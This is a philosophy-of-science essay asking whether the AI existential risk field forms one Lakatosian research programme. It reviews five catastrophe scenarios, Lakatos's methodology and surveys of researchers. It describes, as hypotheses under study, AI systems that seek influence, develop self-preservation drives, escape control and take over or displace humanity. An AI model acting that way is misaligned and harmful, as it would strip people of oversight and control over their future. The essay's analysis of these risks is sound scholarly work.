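# Research traditions, disciplinary matrices and family resemblance as descriptions of the AI existential risk field

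## Lakatos's research programme and the five risk scenarios

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another outcome that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. One such outcome is that people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them.

Since the 2000s a growing number of researchers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk. Here, a proponent is anyone who argues that this risk is serious enough to act on, for whatever reason. Proponents agree on the conclusion much more than on the reasons for it. One expects a single machine to seize control of the world. Another finds that far-fetched and worries about a nuclear war that nobody would have started without AI. Some of the reasons contradict each other, since a machine takeover within weeks would rule out a decline over decades.

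People in the AI existential risk field may share a theory, in which case a good objection to the theory is a good objection to all of them. Or they may share only a label, in which case the success or failure of one argument has no bearing on the others. Philosophers have developed several concepts for cases in between. The strictest is the research programme of Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics. Looser candidates are Larry Laudan's research tradition (a long-lived set of assumptions about what exists and how to study it), Thomas Kuhn's disciplinary matrix (what the members of a scientific community share, from models to values) and Ludwig Wittgenstein's family resemblance (overlapping similarities with no feature common to all).

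### Five routes to catastrophe

A risk scenario describes how advanced AI could lead to existential catastrophe. Five scenarios have dominated the discussion, and researchers disagree sharply about which is most likely.

In single-system takeover, one AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world, and the future contains very little that people value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing about the danger in the 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom first described this scenario. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes many other scenarios, but this is the one most readers remember.

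Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, added two more scenarios in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. In the influence-seeking AI scenario, developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence. Once those systems are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.

In another of Christiano's scenarios, drift towards easy-to-measure goals, AIs pursue what people can measure (such as fewer reported crimes) instead of what people care about (fewer crimes). Humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future, without any grab for power. Because the loss is only partial, this is the one scenario of the five where it is fair to ask whether the loss is large enough to be existential.

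The usual reference for AI-worsened war is a 2018 research agenda by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In this scenario, humans fight a war that ends in an existential catastrophe, which would not have happened without developments in AI. The immediate cause is people's deliberate use of AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons.

Deliberate misuse covers the remaining cases in which one or more actors intentionally misuse AI, leading to an existential catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described such risks in 2016. In both the war and misuse scenarios, the AI may do exactly what its operators want.

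### Why scientists keep theories that fail

In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a BBC radio talk, Lakatos (1973) disputed Karl Popper's view that a theory is scientific only if its defenders can name in advance an observation that would make them give it up. He objected that good scientists don't do this. When Newton published his *Principia*, it was common knowledge that his theory could not properly explain the motion of the Moon, but Newtonians kept the theory. Lakatos thought that if Popper had asked a Newtonian which experiment would make him abandon it, the Newtonian might have been as unable to answer as any Marxist.

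Logic permits this stubbornness. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation do not by themselves imply anything about what an astronomer will see tonight. To get a prediction, the astronomer has to add the positions, masses and velocities of the planets, plus assumptions about the telescope and the atmosphere. Write $C$ for the laws, $B$ for everything added to them and $O$ for the predicted observation:

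$$(C \wedge B) \rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg(C \wedge B)$$

Something in $C$ or $B$ is false, but we can't tell which from the argument alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this difficulty "holist underdetermination". It arises whenever a hypothesis needs outside assumptions before it has observable consequences, as nearly all hypotheses do.

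Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, based his definition of a research programme on how scientists decide in practice which claims to revise when a prediction fails. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core and a plan for developing it. The hard core consists of the claims that members of the programme have decided to keep. For Newtonians, these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The protective belt consists of the auxiliary assumptions that they change instead, such as the number of planets or the way the atmosphere bends light. Each theory in the series is the hard core plus one version of the belt.

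The important word is "decided". Nothing in the nature of a claim makes it part of a hard core; members of the programme shield it, and they could have shielded something else. (Laudan's complaint, according to the lecture slides in NYU's *After Kuhn*, was that ideas also move in and out of the core.)

Lakatos called the decision to spare the core the negative heuristic. Its partner, the positive heuristic, is a set of hints about what to work on next and how to elaborate the belt. Newton's own work is the best example. He began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like Sun. His third law rules that arrangement out, so he let Sun and planet both circle their common centre of gravity. He added more planets, at first without any forces between them. Then he replaced the points with balls, because a point with mass would have infinite density, and working out the mathematics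 of the balls delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. No awkward observation prompted the move to a common centre or to balls. In Lakatos's telling, Newton began to look more anxiously at the facts only when he let the planets pull on one another.

So the members of a research programme need a shared plan of work as well as a shared belief. The plan must give them enough to work on even if nobody criticises their ideas.

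### Progressive and degenerating change

Scientists who can always blame the protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses could defend any theory forever, however bad it is. Lakatos used to give his students an imaginary example. A planet strays slightly from its predicted path. A Newtonian keeps the theory of gravitation and proposes that a small unknown planet is disturbing the first one, then calculates its orbit. Telescopes find nothing, so he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the small planet, calculates where the cloud must be and sends up a satellite. When the satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that the theory behind its instruments is wrong and proposes a new one.

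Lakatos thought the astronomer's series of excuses could be a success, because each excuse is also a new claim that somebody can check. A strict Popperian would see a refusal to admit that the theory had failed. If the astronomer had said that the cloud was there but that no instrument could ever detect it, he would have protected the hard core just as well, but nobody would have had anything to look for.

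That difference is the basis of Lakatos's standard of appraisal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) divides into two conditions. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new theory in the series predicts something its predecessor did not. It is empirically progressive if some of those new predictions come true, though Lakatos asked only for intermittent success, not success at every step. A programme that meets both conditions is progressive. A programme is degenerating if its members change the protective belt only to accommodate what is already known, or if its new predictions keep failing. Whether a prediction counts as new depends partly on rivals, so a programme gets no credit for predicting what a competing programme or common sense already predicts.

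Lakatos's standard example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society. When it came in Russia instead, they explained why afterwards. Lakatos had a personal stake in the example. He had been a Stalinist official in Hungary and later a prisoner of the regime, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that he wanted a criterion that Soviet Marxism would fail. That does not make the criterion bad, but it is a reason to be careful when applying it to a field one already dislikes.

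They should also be slow to judge a programme. Lakatos thought that a young programme may need decades before it produces confirmed predictions, and that sticking with a degenerating one is not dishonest so long as its members keep the record of failures public. Someone in his own circle judged too early. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, argued that the environmental programme for explaining group differences in IQ scores was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence of massive differences between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

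### Neptune, and the planet that was not there

The discovery of Neptune is the closest historical parallel to Lakatos's imaginary case, though here astronomers found the planet they had predicted. Krajnović (2016) reviews the episode in *The contrivance of Neptune*. After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers learned that earlier observers had recorded it 17 times, mistaking it for a star. These records let them trace its path over a large part of an orbit, but no orbit they calculated fitted both the older observations and those made after 1781. The error in its predicted position nearly vanished around 1830 but was larger than ever by the 1840s, even though astronomers had allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn.

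Alexis Bouvard, who compiled the tables of Uranus's motion, blamed the old observers for the discrepancies, until new observations also departed from his tables. Others proposed that a comet had struck the planet, that some medium was slowing it down or that it had a massive moon, but none of these explanations fitted the data. The remaining possibilities were that the law of gravity was different that far from the Sun or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

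All of these proposals except the one about gravity change the protective belt. Lahav and Massimi (2014), in *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*, use the same terms and count the number of planets in the solar system as part of the belt. A few people did challenge the core, including Friedrich Bessel, who suggested a departure from Newton's inverse-square law in the 1820s. According to Lahav and Massimi, experiments had ruled out his idea by the 1840s.

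Urbain Le Verrier never doubted Newton's theory. In June 1846 he used the errors in Uranus's predicted position to work out the orbit of a planet that could have caused them, and he predicted that its longitude on 1 January 1847 would be 325°, give or take about 10°. By the end of August he had refined the figure and added that the planet should show a visible disc. His letter asking for a search reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September. That night Galle read out the positions of stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart, until they found one that was not on it. By the next night it had moved. By Krajnović's figures, Le Verrier had predicted a longitude of 325°58′ and the planet was at 326°57′, just under one degree away.

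Popper described the new planet as an auxiliary hypothesis that sheltered Newton's theory from falsification. The hypothesis did shelter the theory, but unlike Bouvard's complaint about careless observers, it also gave astronomers a place to point a telescope. The change was progressive because they found a planet there. Le Verrier's June paper had placed it at 38 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, following a numerical rule of thumb for the spacing of the planets, but Neptune orbits at about 30. The programme still gained from this false theory, which illustrates the Stanford Encyclopedia's point that a programme may progress even though every theory in it is refuted.

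Le Verrier then tried the same kind of repair for Mercury. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newtonian calculations allow, so he postulated another planet, Vulcan, to account for the difference. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity, which replaced the hard core itself, later explained the shift. Le Verrier could not have known from the form of the repair that it would work for Uranus and fail for Mercury. He could find out only by observation.

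### What a failed prediction counts against

The unit of appraisal is the thing that evidence supports or counts against, such as a theory or a programme. Changing the unit can reverse a verdict even when the facts stay the same. In 1840, the observed position of Uranus refuted the theory that combined Newton's laws with the seven planets then known. It did not damage the Newtonian programme, and Newtonians counted it as a success six years later, when it led to the discovery of Neptune.

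Lakatos blamed some well-known confusions on people failing to distinguish a single theory from a series of theories. Critics could say both that facts had refuted Marxism and that Marxism was irrefutable. Both claims sound right because the first is about a particular theory and the second is about a series of theories that Marxism's defenders keep revising.

According to Lakatos, when rival programmes share a subject, their first models usually deal with different parts of it. In early optics, Newton's followers modelled refraction, while Christiaan Huygens's followers, who took light to be a wave, modelled interference. A wrong prediction about refraction would have been a problem only for the Newtonians. The claim that "optics" had failed would have had no clear meaning, because optics was not a single programme.

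Suppose a proponent predicts that AI systems will leap from modest to world-dominating abilities within days, but the change actually takes years. The failure refutes one version of single-system takeover. If the whole field is one research programme and the sudden leap belongs to its protective belt, proponents may replace that assumption, and the remaining question is whether the replacement predicts anything new. If the five risk scenarios belong to separate programmes, the failure counts against single-system takeover but has no bearing on deliberate misuse. Critics and proponents will each be tempted to choose the description that suits their side, but either choice needs independent support.

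### Three tests for a description

Any candidate description of the field should face the same three questions.

1. Does it include the people and arguments that are usually part of the field, without including their opponents?
2. Does it explain what proponents do when an argument weakens?
3. Does it settle what evidence counts for or against what?

Membership is hard to define because a description loose enough to cover all the proponents can easily include sceptics too. "People who want to explain the motions of the planets" doesn't distinguish the Newtonians from the followers of Descartes, who wanted the same thing but thought Newton was wrong. Similarly, a sceptic about AI risk may accept that AI will transform the economy, that its goals could go astray and that governments ought to regulate it, and still put the chance of an existential catastrophe close to zero.

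When an argument for AI existential risk is weakened, its proponents can repair it, as Le Verrier repaired the theory of Uranus, or lower their estimate of the risk. They can also turn from single-system takeover to deliberate misuse and go on recommending much the same precautions. Changing scenarios in this way alters the premises while keeping the conclusion, unlike the response of the astronomer in Lakatos's imaginary case, who keeps his premises and alters his predictions. A description that treats both responses as ordinary repairs to a protective belt needs to identify the core that the belt protected.

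Lakatos counted confirmed new predictions in favour of a research programme, but this standard is hard to meet in the AI existential risk field. The catastrophe that proponents warn about cannot serve as confirmation, because nobody would be in a position to use it afterwards. Support has to come from earlier and smaller predictions, such as how AI systems behave when training happens to reward influence, or what governments do with AI in a military crisis. A description of the field could correctly sort every proponent from every opponent and still leave open which of the five scenarios a confirmed prediction supports.

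## How far proponents disagree about the route to catastrophe

Someone who calls the AI existential risk field "plural" could mean three things. Different people may expect different catastrophes. A single person may assign probabilities to several scenarios without settling on one. And people who expect the same scenario may have unrelated arguments for it.

Proponents can be undecided about the route, disagree with each other about it, or have different reasons for expecting the same one, and any of these can happen without the others. If every proponent gave each of the five scenarios a 20% share, they would all be undecided but would agree with each other. If half were certain of single-system takeover and half of deliberate misuse, they would disagree even though nobody was undecided. Neither distribution shows which arguments proponents rely on. Ten people who are certain of single-system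 takeover might each have a different reason for it, and a good objection to one reason would not affect the other nine people.

A hard core in Lakatos's sense exists only where people have decided to protect it. A split among proponents over the route to catastrophe suggests several hard cores, each with its own defenders, but proponents who are undecided about the route may not have decided to protect anything.

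### The 2020 survey

The most direct evidence of researchers' credences is six years old. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, in their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, put the five scenarios to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that each scenario, or some "other" one, was the cause. They did not ask what anyone should do about the scenarios.

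The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". The means were higher (15% to 18%, and 25% for "other") because a few people gave very large figures. Every option had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more.

The field as a whole had no favourite, but most individuals did have opinions. An indifferent respondent would have given each of the six options about 17%, but 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three scenarios such low odds. They didn't hold these opinions firmly, as the median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 ("I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

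The median respondent put a combined 50% on the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals: single-system takeover, influence-seeking AIs and drift towards easy-to-measure goals. Describing the field as a theory about misaligned AI would therefore leave out about half of what its researchers thought might happen.

Sixty-nine per cent of respondents had also lowered their probability for single-system takeover since their first year in the field, which fits a shift in the arguments that Tom Adamczewski had already described. As Clarke, Carlier and Schuett point out, a respondent could have lowered her figure without coming to doubt a fast takeoff or any other premise of the scenario. Conditional probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anyone who hears of a new scenario and takes it seriously must take probability away from an old one. Nearly all the alternatives to single-system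 takeover had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

The researchers also disagreed widely about the size of the risk, which the conditional question does not measure. Scott Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full results, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that their estimates of the overall risk ran from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%. He also found that people tended slightly to worry most about the scenarios closest to their own work. Policy people leaned towards war and misuse and technical people towards failures of optimisation, but the gap was only roughly 10% against 15%, as far as he could read it off the graphs. If the field consisted of separate schools with separate training, occupation ought to predict people's answers better than that.

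### Camps, or one list weighted differently?

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett measured disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between individual answers and the mean answer. To make sense of the result one needs to know how large it could have been. Imagine six equal camps, each of which puts 100% on its own option and nothing on the rest. The mean for every option is then one sixth. One respondent in six is five sixths above the mean, and the other five are one sixth below it:

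$$\frac{1}{6}\left(1-\frac{1}{6}\right)+\frac{5}{6}\left(\frac{1}{6}-0\right)=\frac{5}{18}\approx 27.8\%$$

The survey's figures ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points, a third to two thirds of the polarised value, and the figure for single-system takeover was 13. The obvious reading is that researchers share a list of scenarios but weight them differently, and have not formed separate schools.

I​t is a reasonable reading, but the number alone can't establish it. Suppose the six camps are real but their members are modest. Each person puts probability $p$ on the camp's favourite and divides the remainder evenly among the other five options. The same calculation gives

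$$\text{mean absolute deviation}=\frac{6p-1}{18}$$

A deviation of 13 points requires $p$ to be about 56%, with roughly 9% for each of the other options. Six genuine schools would produce the same figure as the survey if their members admitted that they may be wrong.

A model with no schools fits about as well. If every way of dividing 100% among six options were equally likely, and each respondent picked one at random, the deviation would be about 11 points. The middle half of the answers for any one option would lie between about 6% and 24%. For single-system takeover, the real middle half lay between 5% and 20%. In the model with modest camps, nearly everyone outside the camp that favours an option gives that option 9%, which is far too uniform to match the real answers. A smooth spread of opinion therefore fits the quartiles better than six uniform camps do, though camps with some internal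 variety could produce similar quartiles.

Distinguishing these possibilities requires looking at each person's answers across all the scenarios. If schools exist, people who rate single-system takeover highly should also give similar answers to each other about misuse and war. But Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published only an abbreviated version of their results, one scenario at a time. They also warned that the scenarios were not entirely mutually exclusive and that they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again.

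Even with better data, a survey of credences would not identify research programmes, because Lakatos defined a programme by what its members protect and work on, not by how probable they think each option is. A physicist can spend her career on one theory while giving its rival a 40% chance. Two researchers might likewise give identical probabilities for all six options but work in different programmes, or give very different probabilities and work in the same one.

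### What newer surveys ask

More recent surveys include similar questions, but not the same one. For the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the organisers of a February 2026 summit asked attendees how large the risk was and how the community should divide its resources. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but did not say by which route. One organiser did report that attendees had strongly upvoted memos calling for more attention to risks from aligned AI (AI that does what its operators want). Those risks could include deliberate misuse and wars made worse by AI.

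In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The list covered harms of every sort, not just existential ones. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%. The experts' choices were widely spread, but many of the experts may not be proponents, and five years is a short horizon for some of the scenarios.

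*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how language models answered when asked for the primary cause of a catastrophe assumed to have already happened. This is the right conditional question, but the models had learned from human writing, so their answers can't count as an independent poll. The answer options still show that the amount of disagreement a survey finds depends on how its designers group the scenarios. One option, a competitive AI race, covers automated warfare that spirals out of control, companies that automate until society depends on their machines, and AIs that displace humanity by evolutionary pressure. In the 2020 list, these would fall under at least two scenarios.

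The boundaries between scenarios have also shifted since 2020. "Other" got the largest share in that year's survey, and most of the scenarios respondents described under it had no public write-up. *Gradual disempowerment* is one that now does. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two 2025 accounts of this kind, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues. In the second, people gradually lose influence over key social systems as AI outperforms human experts in one connected domain after another. Anyone repeating the 2020 survey would have to decide whether this is a sixth scenario or a better version of drift towards easy-to-measure goals.

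### Tools, agents and seven safety researchers

The main division may instead be more basic, over what AI is. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. Field reports two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

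The evidence for two groups is weaker than it sounds. Field inferred them from correlations between statements, but statements can correlate without people falling into two camps, just as height and weight do. The answers also overlap considerably, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both.

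According to the abstract of Field's paper, only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Later in the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. A table gives 63% as the share who had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The remaining 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least that many had heard of it and the abstract must be wrong. Field's broader point that most respondents did not know one of the central ideas behind the takeover scenarios still holds.

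Only 9.3% of the sample were safety researchers, so the survey mostly shows how proponents differ from everyone else. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* has the same limitation, as only 3% of the AI researchers in that survey named existential threat as their greatest worry. Field gives separate averages for safety researchers, but all of them are multiples of one-seventh (1.57, 3.71 and so on), so apparently only seven safety researchers answered.

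Those seven answers are too few to generalise from, but the safety researchers unexpectedly differed from academics much more about the danger than about the claim that is supposed to explain it. On a five-point scale of agreement, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, and academics averaged 3.27. On whether self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI, the averages were 3.71 and 3.35 respectively.

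One explanation is that a person can be a proponent without holding the agent view. An AI tool under human control can still help a dictator or start a war. One of Field's respondents said the top misconception was that catastrophic risk stems from rogue AI. The respondent attributed the risk to slow structural harms, including autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation, and this reason for worry would remain even if AI could never have goals of its own.

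### The arguments pessimists give

Surveys of credence leave out the third kind of plurality, the variety of arguments for a single scenario. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, come closest to cataloguing it. They had two language models independently extract reasoning chains from nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show with many AI researchers among its guests, and a third model reconcile the results. A reasoning chain is a conclusion together with the premises the speaker states or assumes.

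Koçak and colleagues found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They then had the models group chains that relied on the same causal mechanism. The pessimists used 32 mechanisms, and the table lists the eight with the most chains. Koçak and colleagues did not use the five scenarios, so the matches in the last column are approximate.

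| Mechanism | Chains | Speakers | Nearest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | 14 | 12 | Single-system takeover or influence-seeking AIs |
| Technology outruns human wisdom and oversight | 11 | 10 | Partly deliberate misuse, partly accident |
| Self-improving AI escapes control | 10 | 10 | Single-system takeover or influence-seeking AIs |
| AI progress outpaces safety work | 9 | 9 | None in particular |
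| Concentrated AI power enables authoritarian control | 7 | 7 | Deliberate misuse |
| AI makes humans obsolete and succeeds them | 7 | 6 | None in particular |
| The intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable | 6 | 4 | Single-system takeover or influence-seeking AIs |
| Complacency and denial delay safety work | 6 | 6 | None in particular |

After these, the number of speakers per mechanism falls quickly. Fourteen of the 32 mechanisms come from only one speaker each, including one about sex robots making men unnecessary. AI-worsened war hardly appears, although it got about as much probability as the other scenarios in 2020. The nearest mechanism is a single chain about militarised robots. No mechanism closely matches drift towards easy-to-measure goals. Either podcast guests worry about different things from safety researchers, or some scenarios are less exciting to discuss in an interview.

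Some of the common mechanisms, such as safety work lagging behind progress or people being complacent, would make almost any scenario more likely. A proponent who relies mainly on such premises could change her mind about the route and keep most of her argument. This is relevant to whether the scenarios share enough premises to have one hard core.

Other proposed mechanisms reach catastrophe from different premises. In the most common one, a superintelligent system pursues goals that aren't ours, adopts sub-goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, and displaces humanity because most possible goals leave no room for humans. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and one of the most pessimistic guests, argues from software engineering. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex program ever written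 to stay free of bugs for a century or more while rewriting itself. Evidence that most goals do leave room for humans would undermine the first argument but not Yampolskiy's, and a breakthrough in software verification would do the reverse.

The extraction of individual chains seems fairly reliable. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains from 30 of the summaries that the models had worked from, and accepted 196 without reservation. But they did not check how the chains were grouped into mechanisms, and the authors used their own judgement to sort the mechanisms under larger questions. A stricter grouping might have produced fifteen mechanisms, and a looser one fifty. The models also supplied premises that speakers had left unstated, on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent, and 76% of the conclusions in the corpus needed at least one such premise.

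Pessimists are not always proponents either. One of the 32 "pessimistic" mechanisms is that talk of a superintelligent uprising distracts people from the harm AI does now, a complaint usually made by the field's critics.

The study mainly compared pessimists with optimists. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82% of those pairs, and about two thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned causes or forecasts. Nobody has reported a comparison of pessimists with one another, which would be the most useful one here. It would be easy to run with the study's deposited prompts and data. If it showed that pessimists regularly contradict one another's premises, that would be better evidence for separate schools than any spread of probabilities.

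### Eighty-one papers

Academic papers are more deliberate than podcast interviews, but they are no more consistent with one another. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases of peer-reviewed work, Scopus and Web of Science, in September 2024. They had 188 results after removing duplicates and narrowed these to 81 papers, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. They call the discourse fragmented. Authors disagree about what AI is and when it might escape control, and often leave artificial general intelligence undefined.

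They write as critics, describing some authors' confidence as quasi-messianic and concluding that the futures in question are closer to wishful worries than to anything policymakers should prioritise. They mostly report their findings in phrases like "many papers" and "a considerable proportion", without counts, so a reader can't tell whether a given view has five adherents or fifty. The 81 papers also include rebuttals, such as David Thorstad's argument against runaway growth in machine intelligence, so some of the fragmentation is just disagreement between proponents and opponents.

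The sample is also poorly suited to finding the five scenarios, because it leaves out books, blogs and preprints and so misses the usual references for most of them. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases don't cover all the views in the field. Their search terms included "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", and their research questions are about loss of control, so they were likely to find more about machines that seize power than about people who misuse them.

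The papers in their sample all concern loss of control, but their arguments for the danger have little in common. Harvey expects AI to develop motives of its own once it becomes aware of its mortality. Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, asks only whether it will beat humans at things like planning, persuasion and hacking. Leggett thinks the corporate market is already an out-of-control machine whose single goal is a return on capital. Proof that computers can't be conscious would seriously undermine Harvey's argument but wouldn't affect Dung's or Leggett's.

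## Whether one hard core can cover the field

The field could have a hard core even though its proponents disagree. Lakatos expected the theories in a programme to conflict, as Newton's one-planet model conflicts with his many-planet model. He even tolerated contradictions inside a core. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom rested on inconsistent claims, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought Bohr was right to set the inconsistency aside for a while and keep working. So a theory that predicts a takeover within weeks and one that predicts a decline over decades could, in principle, belong to the same programme.

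A programme can also consist of many separate hypotheses around a single core. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) gives this description of research that models the brain with artificial neural networks. If the AI existential risk field has such a core, someone should be able to state it.

### Three requirements on a hard core

A hard core for a whole field must meet three requirements. All members must share it, because sharing it makes their theories one series. Opponents must reject it. It must also direct research by giving members a reason to work on some things and leave others alone.

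Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, described a doctrine that meets all three. Descartes and his followers held that the universe is a huge clockwork in which a push is the only cause of motion. This discouraged Cartesians from working on theories that contradicted it, such as Newton's theory of gravity, which acts at a distance, and encouraged them to look for auxiliary hypotheses that would reconcile it with the elliptical orbits of the planets.

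The argument that the AI existential risk field has nothing comparable runs as follows.

1. If the field is one research programme, all proponents share some claim, or set of claims, that opponents reject and that directs research.
2. Anything that all proponents share is either something many opponents also accept, or just the conclusion that a catastrophe is likely enough to act on.
3. The bare conclusion does not direct research.
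4. So the field is not one research programme.

The first premise follows from what a hard core is for. The third is a point of logic. "AI could cause a catastrophe by some route or other" means that the first scenario could happen, or the second, and so on. A prediction follows from "A or B" only if it follows from A and also follows from B. The bare conclusion therefore predicts only what all five scenarios predict, which is very little apart from the catastrophe itself. (Proponents may still share an aim, such as preventing the catastrophe, but an aim is not a claim that evidence could refute.)

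That leaves the second premise, which can only be checked claim by claim.

### Six premises and five scenarios

The table lists six premises that often appear in arguments for AI existential risk. "Necessary" means the scenario, as usually described, could not happen without the premise. "Helps" means the premise makes the scenario more likely. Some entries are debatable.

| Premise | Single-system takeover | Influence-seeking AIs | Drift towards easy-to-measure goals | AI-worsened war | Deliberate misuse |
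|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes powerful enough to decide humanity's future | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary, but many modest systems may be enough | Helps | Usually necessary |
| AI systems have goals that conflict with ours | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary in a weak sense | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| One system dominates | Necessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
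| Capability jumps suddenly | Necessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Humans intend harm or fight | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Competition hastens deployment | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

No premise is necessary for all five scenarios. Only single-system takeover requires a single dominant system and a sudden jump in capability, though outsiders often think the whole field holds these premises. Each scenario requires either the premise about conflicting goals or the one about human hostility, but not both, so a core containing either would exclude two or three scenarios.

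Competition makes every scenario more likely, and it could direct research, for instance into agreements between rival developers. But it doesn't pick out proponents, because plenty of people who think the risk is negligible would agree that companies and governments are racing each other, and many of them welcome the race.

The first premise comes closest to being shared, but a war scenario doesn't always require it. An early-warning system that wrongly reports a missile launch could start a nuclear war without being powerful itself, since the missiles would do the damage.

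### Two premises, or one conclusion?

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, is the best-developed attempt to reduce the case for AI existential risk to a few claims. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper then describes four ways humanity might survive. The first premise is false if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough (a technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). If powerful systems do arrive, the second premise may still be false, either because their goals give them no reason to destroy us (alignment) or because people can reliably detect and disable the systems that have such a reason (oversight).

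So anyone who is optimistic because of alignment or oversight accepts the first premise. Critics of the usual talk about advanced AI can also expect it to become very capable. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject artificial general intelligence as a flawed concept, but the word "superhuman" in their title suggests that they don't expect AI to stay weak. One of them, Yann LeCun, is perhaps the best-known scientist to dismiss existential risk from AI, so the premise does not exclude opponents. It does exclude at least one kind of proponent, the campaigner who is confident of winning a worldwide ban. She rejects the premise as a forecast, even though she campaigns only because she fears powerful AI.

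The phrase "extremely powerful" also changes meaning from one scenario to another. It suggests a superintelligence, but Cappelen and colleagues allow for "supernumerosity", in which millions of AIs of roughly human ability together control large parts of the economy and of weapons systems.

Vredenburgh, in a reply to their article, extends the idea. She borrows Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, where someone with central control triggers an abrupt disaster, and accumulative risks, where AI spreads through politics, the economy and the military until these connected systems are so fragile that one shock can bring them down. She compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis that no single bank causes. Banks hold less and less cash and cover shortfalls by borrowing from one another, which works until reserves fall below a tipping point. On this view, a technical plateau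 would not make us safe, because people could go on building fragile institutions out of the AI they already had. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the first premise as a core, because a proponent who expects drift towards easy-to-measure goals could deny that any AI system will ever be extremely powerful.

Perhaps the core is the two premises taken together. Write $E$ for "AI becomes extremely powerful" and $D$ for "AI destroys humanity":

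$$E \wedge (E \rightarrow D) \;\equiv\; E \wedge D \;\equiv\; D$$

The first step is ordinary logic, and the second depends on a definition. Cappelen and colleagues use "extremely powerful" AI to mean systems with the capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival, so AI could hardly destroy humanity without first becoming extremely powerful. Accepting both premises therefore amounts to accepting the conclusion and nothing more.

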